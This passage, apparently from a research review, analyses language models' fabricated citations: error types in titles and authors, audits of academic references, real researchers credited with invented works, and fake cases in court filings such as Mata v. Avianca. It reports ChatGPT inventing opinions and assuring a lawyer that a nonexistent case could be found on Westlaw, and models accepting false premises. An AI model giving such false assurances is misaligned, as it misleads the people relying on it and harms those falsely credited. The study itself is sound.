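Differences between topics probably account for some of the clustering, since title accuracy ranged from almost zero on some topics to over 90% on others. The higher accuracy at the start of each list would add to it. If accuracy in every field were 1.5 times the average on half the topics and half the average on the others, independent errors within each topic would produce about 2.6% fully correct references. That is well above 0.7% but far below 10.5%. A more extreme split could close more of the gap, so the calculation doesn't prove that the model stores whole records.

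The lookup method could also make errors cluster. If a reference had another paper's DOI, the first check would compare the reference's title and authors with the wrong record. The web search should have corrected many of these cases, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

Chen and colleagues' experiments on neurons offer some support for the idea that fields fail separately. When they switched off the neurons most associated with wrong authors in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, author accuracy rose from 17.5% to 23.7%, while title accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.1%. They tested only about 100 references, so each change was six or seven references. In Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, probes trained on one field worked better on other fields than in Qwen, so how separate the fields are depends on the model.

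### Different errors in titles and authors

"Wrong authors" can mean a missing name or an entirely different group of people. *CiteAudit* distinguishes three kinds of title error and four kinds of author error. The table illustrates them with McGrath and Burke's article. The new title and the replacement authors come from the Concord filing, and the other examples are invented.

| Error | Example |
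|---|---|
| Title: a key term replaced | Binomial confidence intervals for rare diseases |
| Title: paraphrased | Estimating the probability of infrequent outcomes with binomial intervals |
| Title: a new one on a similar topic | A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data |
| Authors: a name added | McGrath, Burke and Lindqvist |
| Authors: a name deleted | McGrath |
| Authors: a name altered | Owen McGraw and Kevin Burke |
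| Authors: the whole list replaced | Dutant and Staffel |

Wrong venues, years and identifiers form a separate group. A reference with errors in two or more fields, such as the Concord reference, counts as compound. The benchmark's designers chose to include 1,000 title errors, 1,000 author errors and 500 errors in other fields, so these counts don't reflect how often each kind occurs in practice.

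Deleted author names are the hardest to classify. *CiteAudit* lists them as hallucinations, yet it instructs its judging model to accept a shortened author list if the remaining surnames agree. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) count initials and "et al." as normal formatting, classify nicknames and alternative transliterations as uncertain, and reserve "hallucinated" for authors that contradict the record. This seems a better starting point for judging real bibliographies, where people often shorten author lists.

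### Why title searches miss these references

All four kinds of author error leave the title intact, so an audit that searches only for titles will treat the reference as genuine. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, audited 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences. They concentrated on references that seemed to cite papers from those conferences or from arXiv, and compared each cited title with database records using the formula

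similarity = 1 − d/L.

Here d is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. The team checked a reference by hand only if no record reached a similarity of 0.9. A real title with entirely wrong authors has d = 0 and a similarity of 1, so the team didn't check it by hand. Small title errors can also pass, since a 60-character title can differ by six characters and still score 0.9.

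The stricter manual check counted a reference as hallucinated if the closest paper differed in at least two key details, such as authors and page numbers. Many misattributed works would have counted as hallucinated under this rule, but the title search had already excluded them. Sakai and colleagues describe their totals as a lower bound.

Zhao and colleagues' search of 111 million references also relied on titles, as did Xu and colleagues' benchmark, so these studies can't show what share of published references misattribute real works.

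### An audit that compared the authors

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, looked for real titles with inconsistent authors. They took 113,588 references from 5,225 computing education publications dated 2021 or later, using the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) digital library's records as of 1 April 2026. Software tried to match each reference to an ACM publication by DOI and then by title, which split the references into two groups.

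| Stage | Matched to an ACM publication | Not matched |
|---|---|---|
| References | 39,620 | 73,968 |
| First selection | 1,278 with too little overlap in authors | 904 that seemed to cite a computing education venue |
| Second selection | 828 after removing false matches | 239 whose titles Semantic Scholar could not match |
| Candidates for fabrication | 225 with author errors | 239 |

The researchers searched for all 464 candidates by hand, and a second reviewer checked those for which the first search found no credible record. They confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. Thirteen matched no publication, and the other 17 had a real title but at least some fabricated author names. Seven of those 17 listed at least one correct author.

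One of the 17 cites "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", a real 2023 conference paper, with the right venue and a working DOI. It credits the paper to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. All three are prominent in the field, but they didn't write it, and they published nothing together that year. Searching for the title or the DOI wouldn't reveal the error.

The audit can't show that misattributed works outnumber invented ones in general, even though 17 out of 30 is more than half. The team compared authors only for references matched to ACM publications. Of the 904 unmatched references that seemed to cite a computing education venue, the team excluded 665 because their titles matched records in Semantic Scholar, and nobody checked their authors. The team also didn't check unmatched references to other venues, which could include more invented works. Both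 counts are therefore too low, by unknown amounts.

The written criteria are also ambiguous. Denny and colleagues say they counted a reference as hallucinated only if they could find no corresponding valid publication record. Taken literally, that would exclude every real title with the wrong authors. They must have also required the record's authors to match, but another team following the same criteria could get a different count.

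### When a wrong author list is a human slip

Most of the author errors in the audit were not confirmed fabrications. Even if all 17 misattributed works were among the 225 references with author errors, the other 208 (92%) did not meet the researchers' standard for fabrication. The most common error by far was a missing author, sometimes from the middle of the list. One reference to a brain-imaging study listed Krueger, Santander, Weimer and Leach but left out Huang and Liu, an omission that a tired person or reference software could easily make.

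Some apparent errors weren't in the papers. In 229 of the 828 records the coders examined, the ACM's data differed from the reference printed in the PDF, often because of "et al." or a special character. In one record, "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". Authors can also change their names legally, so a correct reference may not match an older record.

A reference is more suspicious when every author is wrong, especially if other details are false too. Another of the hallucinated references listed four wrong authors for a real paper on teacher training and gave its first page as 974, though no paper in that volume begins on that page. Someone who accidentally copied the authors from a neighbouring entry would usually list people who had written something together, so a copying mistake is a less likely explanation for a list of well-known researchers who have never collaborated.

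The dates also point towards language models. The audit covered references published from 2021 onwards, but all the confirmed cases appeared in 2025 and 2026. If people often replaced entire author lists by accident, some cases should have appeared in the earlier years. This is fairly good evidence about the group as a whole, although 17 cases is a small number and the coders could see when each paper was published.

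A wrong author list is much weaker evidence about any one author. As Sakai and colleagues point out, someone may copy a reference that already contains the error from Google Scholar or a reference manager. The Concord reference is unusual because a lawyer described under penalty of perjury how it came about. Most published references have no such account, and the error alone can't show whether the citing author used a language model or copied someone else's mistake.

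## Real authors given works they never wrote, and sources invented outright

On 9 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They got three different answers, all wrong. The real title is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (Kalai, 2001).

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
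| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| Real dissertation | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

All three answers attribute an invented work to a real person, but each title suits a computer scientist who works on learning algorithms. DeepSeek-R1's title is close to the real one, with different adjectives. GPT-4o got the university right and missed the year by one. The question supplied Kalai's name, so the example only shows how a model fills in a title. When someone asks for sources on a topic, the model also has to choose the authors.

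### Invented articles in real journals

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) is one of the larger early studies of whole references. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge, each with at least five scholarly sources. They then searched for all 636 references and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's 222 were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's 414. One GPT-3.5 review came with a warning that its bibliography entries were only samples. Both models are long out of date, so these rates don't describe current models, but the details of the fabricated references are still useful.

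Most of the fabricated citations contained real names, but the names Walters and Wilder counted were those of journals, publishers and organisations. Only 2% of each model's fabricated articles were in an invented journal, which for GPT-3.5 is about two articles out of 93. Fabricated chapters were more often in invented books, at 57% for GPT-3.5 and 19% for GPT-4, though these percentages are based on only about seven and 16 chapters respectively. The difference is still what one would expect if models depend on repetition, because a journal's name appears in references to thousands of articles, while an edited book's title appears in far fewer references.

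Walters and Wilder didn't count how many of the listed authors were real people. They treated a reference as real only if both its title and its authors matched or nearly matched an existing work, so a real title with entirely wrong authors counted as fabricated. The 55% and 18% figures therefore combine all three types.

### A hundred references from one conference

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester tried to separate the types of fabrication in 100 references. The references came from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, which had scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues at GPTZero published them with a comment on each in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*.

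Ansari gave each reference one code for its main fault and one for a secondary fault. There were 100 references, so the counts are also percentages.

| Fault | Main | Secondary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | 1 | "Leveraging large language models for financial forecasting", by J. Smith and A. Patel, in a journal that doesn't exist |
| Partial corruption | 27 | 3 | "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", credited to nine people who published a different paper together that year |
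| Borrowed identifier | 4 | 29 | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", with an arXiv number that opens an unrelated paper |
| Placeholder | 2 | 4 | A 2023 driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title with no real work behind it | 1 | 63 | "Progress in mechanistic interpretability", credited to N. Nanda, probably a researcher who wrote similar articles |

Ansari concluded that models mostly invent whole references instead of altering real ones, and that 100% of the references had "compound" faults. The figure is 100% because the coding procedure required a secondary code for every reference. The most common secondary code, for a plausible title, is also not much of an extra fault, because a reference to a nonexistent article needs some title and a language model will nearly always produce one that suits the subject.

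The 66% has a different problem, which is that one of Ansari's examples doesn't fit the definition of total fabrication. Ansari defined it as having no overlap with any real work, including an invented venue, but the example is a paper supposedly given at ICASSP, a real signal-processing conference. GPTZero said that the publication doesn't exist in only two of its 100 comments. One of those two is about the Smith and Patel article in the table, so that article is an unusually pure example of an invented source.

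GPTZero's staff found no match for either the authors or the title of 69 references, which probably include most of Ansari's total fabrications. The people listed may still be real, since "no match" only means that the staff found no paper with that title by those people. One of the 69, "Neural surgery for memorisation", lists the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun as a co-author. Another lists Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper. Under the three questions, these two references are invented works under real names, not wholly invented sources.

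Partial corruption mixes opposite errors. The power-system reference has real authors and an invented title. Another of Ansari's examples has the real title of a paper on testing language models' reasoning, but leaves out two of its authors and adds someone else. GPTZero's comments allow a rough sorting of the 31 references outside the 69:

- About 12 have the title of a real paper and at least some authors who didn't write it.
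- About 11 credit identifiable researchers with a title that isn't theirs. One gives the economist Claudia Goldin a 2014 article called "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap", with volume and page numbers that belong to an unrelated article.
- The other eight are too garbled to sort from the comments.

One of the 12 is assembled almost entirely from two real papers. It credits "DeepFM", a paper on predicting which adverts people click, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba at a 2015 conference. Kingma and Ba published a different paper at that conference.

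At least one supposed total fabrication turned out to be a garbled reference to a real paper. The reference listed "Mineclip", by Mehdi Azabou and others, with the arXiv number of an unrelated paper. The people who had cited it told GPTZero that they meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 preprint by Azabou and different co-authors. Ansari found another reference's error in an earlier preprint, so a model may have copied the error instead of making it up.

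Ansari was the only coder, so it isn't known how often a second person would have agreed, and according to the paper, the line between total fabrication and partial corruption can be ambiguous. The sample is also skewed, with 13 of the 100 references coming from a single paper. GPTZero's software flags references it can't find online, and a real title with the wrong authors is easier to find than an invented title. GPTZero's staff also left out errors that a person could plausibly have made. Misattributed works are therefore probably under-represented.

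A second classification of the same 100 references looks at first like a confirmation. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, ran them through a checking tool, which labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and six "verified". The resemblance to Ansari's 66 and 27 is mostly a coincidence, because the tool's labels come from a score:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

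Each field gets up to 100 points for its similarity to the closest real paper. A reference needs an overall score of 60 to count as partial and 80 to count as verified. If neither the authors nor the journal match at all, a reference reaches 60 only if its title matches perfectly. The partial references averaged 93.6 for title similarity and 8.1 for author similarity.

So roughly a third of the 100 references have a title very close to a real paper's, which is hard to reconcile with 66% having no overlap with anything real. The other titles averaged 45.9, but that figure is hard to interpret because two genuine titles on the same subject can share many words, and Neralla and colleagues didn't measure how similar unrelated titles usually are. The low author scores show that the named people didn't write the closest paper, but not whether those people exist.

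### Which researchers get the credit

Zhao and colleagues examined the names directly, on a much larger scale. They searched for references by title, then looked at the names credited in arXiv references that matched no known work. The title search should leave few real works credited to the wrong people, so the unmatched references can be used to compare invented works under real names with wholly invented sources.

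The pool also contains real works that the databases missed. To allow for these, the team compared the share of unmatched references in each quarter with the share in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. If u₀ is the earlier share and ε is the increase since then, the chance that an unmatched reference is a hallucination is

p = ε/(ε + u₀).

Suppose two references in every 1,000 were unmatched in 2022 and five in every 1,000 are unmatched now. If the three extra references are attributed to hallucination, the probability that an unmatched reference is hallucinated is p = 3/5. A regression used these probabilities to separate the features of hallucinated references from those of ordinary search failures. Students also checked 100 unmatched references from each collection by hand, and the shares they judged hallucinated were consistent with the estimates.

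Linking a shared name to the right person is harder. The method is in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*:

1. The team kept only names with a full first name and surname, and removed middle names.
2. For each name, they collected every paper in Semantic Scholar by anyone with that name.
3. They used SPECTER2, a model that converts a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. They kept a paper only if its distance from the citing paper was below 11.5.
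4. If at least one paper remained, they counted the name as a real researcher.

For comparison, they took real references from papers in the same subfield and month, with equally long reference lists and no unmatched references.

Authors in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher. If that figure is a relative difference, they matched about 78% as often as authors in real references. Some of the names are probably invented, but a large share belong to people who work on the subject. Those people had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in the comparison group. This fits what Niimi and others found about memory, since prominent researchers' names appear more often in the training text and a model is more likely to produce them.

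The size of the difference is less certain than its reported precision implies, because the method separates people with the same name only by subject. If two people called Wei Zhang both work on image recognition, and one has 40 papers and the other 60, the method can treat them as one researcher with 100. This error also occurs in the comparison group, but it would exaggerate the difference if hallucinated references used common names more often.

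*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models to name who wrote real papers. For some ethnic groups, the incorrect names came from a narrower pool than the names in the actual literature. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with distance limits of 11 and 12 and got similar results, so their findings don't seem to depend on the choice of 11.5. But changing the limit can't separate two people who work on the same subject.

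The team also found a milder tilt towards men, with hallucinated references crediting people with male names 6.4 percentage points more often than real references did. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers, so that preference isn't limited to invented works. It may come from the literature that models tend to recommend, or partly from the habits of authors who rely on models.

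### How much comes from real parts

Author lists in hallucinated references look less like real teams. In many sciences the senior researcher's name goes last, and Zhao and colleagues found this pattern 12 percentage points less often in hallucinated references. These references also listed fewer authors. A model may therefore reproduce the names of people who work in a field without reproducing who works with whom. One exception is the power-system reference, whose nine co-authors the model seems to have copied as a group.

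Models can also make up people. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models for short biographies of fictional experts and found that each family of models reused certain names. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93% of its answers, and one version of Claude used "Elena Vasquez" in 66%. In later versions of Claude, Vasquez appeared in 6 to 30% of answers.

These names have reached research databases. On Zenodo, a repository where anyone can deposit documents and get a DOI, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records attributed to two nonexistent journals. The most frequent author name was Elena Vasquez, which appeared on 77 papers. Someone checking whether a cited author exists could now find a publication record for an invented person.

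But the prompts asked for fictional people, and models may produce different names when asked for references. None of the favourite names that Brzozowski and Chung identified appears among the 100 NeurIPS references. Those references include a few stock names, such as John Smith and Jane Doe, but more often the names sound like those of people in the field, and some are the names of real researchers.

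"Recombined from real parts" describes invented works under real names well. The authors and the venue are usually real, the volume often fits the year, and the identifier sometimes belongs to another paper. The title is the part the model is most likely to have composed, though even that may closely follow a real one. The phrase fits wholly invented sources less well, because little more than the journal or conference is real. Almost any title, including a genuine paper's, combines real phrases from its field, so this alone doesn't make a source recombined.

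A checker can expose invented authors such as John Smith and Jane Doe fairly quickly by searching for their names. A search for LeCun will turn up many real papers on neighbouring subjects, so when a reference names a real author, the checker has to look for the particular work.

### What false credit does to the people named

People credited with works they never wrote usually find out by chance. Ben Williamson, who studies education and technology at the University of Edinburgh, was editing a journal when a submitted manuscript credited Williamson with a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), Williamson explains that the citation had the right journal and subjects, but the article didn't exist.

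The phantom education paper with 43 citations that Tay traced is a version that adds Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Williamson and Piattoeva had published together on related topics. A study of this reference, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, concluded that it was a predictable combination of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. If so, different people could get much the same phantom from a model without copying it from one another. Copying probably also spreads the phantom, since each paper that cites it makes it look more genuine to the next person who searches for it.

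A false citation can also attribute to someone an opinion they never expressed on a disputed subject. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial that cited an article on self-censorship in universities by John Skrentny, a professor at the University of California, San Diego. Skrentny hadn't written it and had never submitted anything to the journal named. The same editorial credited Brendan Cantwell, who studies higher education at Michigan State University, with a nonexistent article on academic freedom. A reader who trusted these references would believe both had published arguments they never made. A judge named in an invented court opinion is in a similar position.

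The effect on citation counts is probably less serious for the people named, at least when they are already prominent. A few extra citations make little difference to someone with thousands, and they are an undeserved benefit anyway. Researchers whose real work would have supported the same sentence lose credit. Nobody has measured how much, but the total could be substantial, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were nearly 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025 in just four collections.

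Someone falsely credited with a paper that doesn't exist can't retract it. They can only ask each journal that cited it to issue a correction, and only if they know about it. Denny and colleagues thought the researchers wrongly listed in two of their examples were probably unaware of the error.

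## Invented cases in court filings

Language models also credit real judges with decisions they never wrote. The best-documented example comes from a New York lawsuit in which Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. In March 2023 Mata's lawyers answered with a filing that relied on court decisions nobody else could find. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel traced the parts of three of these decisions to the real cases they belonged to.

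### Taking "Varghese" apart

The best known of the three is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). In it, a federal appeals court supposedly discussed whether a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing an airline, which was the point Mata needed.

| Part | In "Varghese" | What Castel found |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Eleventh Circuit | A real court, whose clerk confirmed that it never issued the opinion |
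| Parties | Varghese and China Southern Airlines | No party called Varghese in that court since at least 2010 |
| Judges | Jordan (author), Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | All real, but Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth Circuit |
| Volume and page | 925 F.3d 1339 | Part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of another court that begins on page 1291 |
| Docket number (the court's file number) | 18-13694 | The number of *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
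| Facts and reasoning | A claim against an airline | Invented |

The invented opinion's account is inconsistent. It starts with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Anish files for one kind of bankruptcy but is later described as being in another, and the text stops without a conclusion. Another invented opinion, "Petersen v. Iran Air", confuses the District of Columbia with Washington State and cites itself as a precedent.

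"Varghese" also quotes earlier decisions, and Castel lists 12 that are wrong in some way. Four don't exist. Six are real and have the right citation, but don't contain the quoted words or don't support the point. The other two have a real case's name and a different case's volume and page:

| Case | Real citation | Citation in "Varghese" |
|---|---|---|
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* | 516 U.S. 217 (Supreme Court, 1996) | 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) |
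| *In re BDC 56 LLC* | 330 F.3d 111 (2d Cir. 2003) | 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) |

Both citations have the right volume number but the wrong reporter. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because each series has hundreds of volumes. American citations put the volume before the reporter, so ChatGPT may have generated the correct number, then the wrong reporter, and then a page, court and year to fit that reporter.

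Castel's findings allow a similar comparison for nine false citations: the three opinions and six of the decisions quoted in "Varghese". In eight, the year matches that of the real case at the cited location, and Castel gives no year for the ninth. Publishers print the volumes in order, so a model can learn which years go with which volumes without remembering any particular case. The court matches in five of the nine. Two of the five, "Petersen" and "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.", give the first page of a real decision by the same court. For these two, the model may have remembered a real citation and attached an invented name to it.

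### The three types in law

All three types of fabricated citation appear in Castel's ruling, if the court or judge counts as the author.

- "Holliday" is a wholly invented source, since the citation describes no real case and names no judge.
- "Zicherman" is a misattributed work, a real Supreme Court decision credited to the Eleventh Circuit.
- "Varghese" is an invented work under a real name, because the text gives Judge Jordan as its author.

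A fabricated citation can change type as more details of the invented case emerge. Lawyers don't usually name the judge when they cite a case, so "Varghese" first appeared as a wholly invented source. It was attributed to a real judge only in April 2023, when the court demanded copies of the decisions and Mata's lawyers filed the text that ChatGPT had written.

In nearly every example, the volume and page are a borrowed identifier. A reporter prints decisions one after another, so almost any page in a volume belongs to some decision. An invented page number therefore leads to a real case unless the volume doesn't exist or isn't that long, whereas an invented DOI often fails to resolve. To catch the error, a reader has to notice that the case on the page has a different name. Lexis and Westlaw, the two main American legal databases, have both occasionally linked an invented case to the real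 one at the same volume and page, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Castel attached the "Varghese" opinion to his ruling with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Both companies loaded the full text into their databases and turned its citations into links, but replaced the text with an image within days. By June 2026 only one other court had cited "Varghese", as an example of the danger, so it has spread far less than the phantom article from Elsevier's style guide.

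### Why the other side looks

A lawyer facing a decisive precedent has a strong reason to read it, because they may be able to argue that it doesn't apply, whereas a journal's reviewers gain little by opening every reference. Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks after the March filing and listed seven decisions they couldn't locate. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyer found that the opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. The appellant's lawyer called them citation or formatting errors, then cited more nonexistent cases in later filings, bringing the total to 23.

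This check is weaker when the opponent has no lawyer or has also relied on a chatbot. Amir (2026) reported in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed the lawyers from a case in June 2026 after learning that both sides had used AI.

A court can also recognise inventions by their content and style. *Harber v HMRC* was the first reported UK decision to find that a litigant had cited AI-generated cases, according to SCL's *False citations*. Felicity Harber had not told HMRC, the UK tax authority, about a taxable gain on a rented property. She appealed against the penalty, arguing that poor mental health gave her a reasonable excuse, according to the tax reference site Ross Martin. Harber, who had no lawyer, gave the tribunal summaries of nine decisions it had supposedly made in earlier cases.

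The tribunal and HMRC were real, but the disputes with taxpayers were invented. The tribunal compared the summaries with real decisions on similar facts. It also noticed that six summaries used the American spelling "favor" and that identical phrases kept recurring, as Legal Futures' *Litigant unwittingly put fake cases generated by AI before tribunal* reports. The tribunal found as a fact that an AI system such as ChatGPT had generated the summaries. It accepted that Harber hadn't known this and didn't know how to check. Her appeal failed, and the judge said it would have failed even without the false cases, according to the Law Gazette.

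### What early models knew about case law

Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases, and he thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine. He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and the answer cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT supplied them.

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately language models answered questions about American court cases. They drew 5,000 real cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin. They asked 14 kinds of question in more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all without search. For questions with a recorded answer, the overall error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. All four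 models are long obsolete, so these rates don't describe current models.

The table gives GPT-4's error rates in percent.

| Question about a real case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18.1 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Which court decided it? | 0.0 | 49.1 | 83.1 |
| What is its citation? | 68.9 | 46.8 | 27.0 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
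| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45.2 | 49.8 | Not asked |
| What is one case it cites? | 82.8 | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| What is its central holding? | At least 60 | At least 83 | At least 77 |

The figures in the last row are minimums. There was no set of correct holdings to check answers against, so Dahl and colleagues asked the question twice for each of 100 cases per court level and counted the answers that contradicted each other. This method misses errors where a model gave the same wrong answer both times.

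Across all the models, errors were least common for Supreme Court cases and most common for district court cases. In three of the four models, errors about Supreme Court cases fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth. Both results fit the pattern with journal articles, which models reproduce better when they are widely cited. The perfect score for naming the Supreme Court means little because the question included the citation, and only that court's decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*.

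In the citation row, by contrast, error rates are lower for the more obscure courts. GPT-4 may have refused to answer more often when it didn't recognise a case, and Dahl and colleagues counted refusals as correct. They say that refusals were rare, but one of their results is hard to explain without many refusals. When they asked GPT-3.5 to quote from appeals court opinions, its error rate was 0% with a plain question and 100% when the prompt included sample answers. The model can't have quoted thousands of opinions correctly with one prompt and none with the other, so it almost certainly declined to answer until the samples showed it what to produce.

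Two other tests by Dahl and colleagues relate to what Schwartz did. His prompts assumed that helpful cases existed. When the researchers asked GPT-4 what year a Supreme Court decision was overruled, though it never had been, the model accepted the false premise 53% of the time. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, and it answered that he could find the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The models in the study, except Llama 2, tended to answer yes when asked whether a case existed, even if it was fake. In one version of the test, Llama 2 denied that any of the real cases existed.

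Every question in the table concerned a real case, so the results don't measure how often a model would invent one when asked for a precedent.

### Counting the cases that courts caught

The fullest count of what reaches the courts is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. It lists decisions from dozens of countries in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. It held 712 cases in December 2025 and 1,455 by mid-May 2026. Robert (2026) put the figure at 2,334 that November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

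Charlotin labels each error by what went wrong (fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented) and by the material involved, such as case law or exhibits. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. "Fabricated" covers all three types of false citation, so the database can't show how often an invented opinion names a real judge or how often a real case has the wrong volume and page. As of June 2026, Lexis planned to label suspect citations more finely, separating wholly fictional citations from fictional names attached to real but unrelated citations.

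Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 American cases, it found that 885 (59%) involved filings by people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved filings by lawyers. In the UK, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

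These figures can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases got past both the opponent and the judge. A case also enters the database only if the court wrote about the problem and somebody noticed the decision. The United States may lead partly because its court records are easier to search. US totals also differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

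The database rarely identifies the software either. In 466 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, the AI tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common of the named tools, but about 30 to 40 entries list a product sold to lawyers.

The number of new cases has fallen. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but the drop is probably smaller than it looks because the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as he finds more cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article, but only 117 cases are dated to the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must have been older decisions.

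The errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court that said in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law.

### What courts punish

Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the March filing without reading any of the cases it cited. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to Mata and to each judge falsely said to have written an opinion.

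Castel had raised the question of a penalty himself, so he could impose one only if he found bad faith. Much of his evidence for it came from the weeks after Avianca's reply. Schwartz had looked for "Varghese", failed to find it and kept quiet. LoDuca got extra time by telling the court he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was away. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca or the court questioned the cases.

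Courts have taken the same view in 2026. Vaquill's summary of recent orders includes *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February and said that a franker response would probably have brought a lighter sanction. In June the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and said that disclosing the AI use and apologising might have reduced the penalty. The largest sum in the American entries involving lawyers is $110,204, from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. The judge said lawyers had attempted a coverup by deleting the fake cases from a filing but keeping the statements of law that relied on them.

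In England, a senior crown prosecutor also cited an invented precedent to the High Court. The prosecutor had taken it from an AI answer that appeared during a web search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation for relying on the case "unsatisfactory".

### Whether sanctions have worked

Publicity and fines have not been enough to stop American lawyers from filing invented cases. *Mata* became famous almost immediately, and other courts had cited it more than 260 times by June 2026. Yet Vaquill's count of entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

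Sanctions may have had some effect despite the rise in cases. Many more lawyers now use AI, and the numbers might have been higher without sanctions. The early years may also be undercounted, because Charlotin only began collecting cases in 2025. The recent fall doesn't prove that sanctions work, since better software could account for it.

Some lawyers have cited fake cases again when a penalty was already likely. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who were caught citing fake cases in 2026 and then filed a corrected brief that contained more. The same thing happened in the New York appeal. The threat of punishment can't do much if lawyers produce the correction the same way they produced the original.

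The penalties are also fairly small. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment of more than a dollar (median $3,000) and 116 record a professional sanction. Some of the others are only warnings. Fines on lawyers do little to deter people who represent themselves. These people make up most of the American entries and may not know how to look up a case, as Harber didn't.

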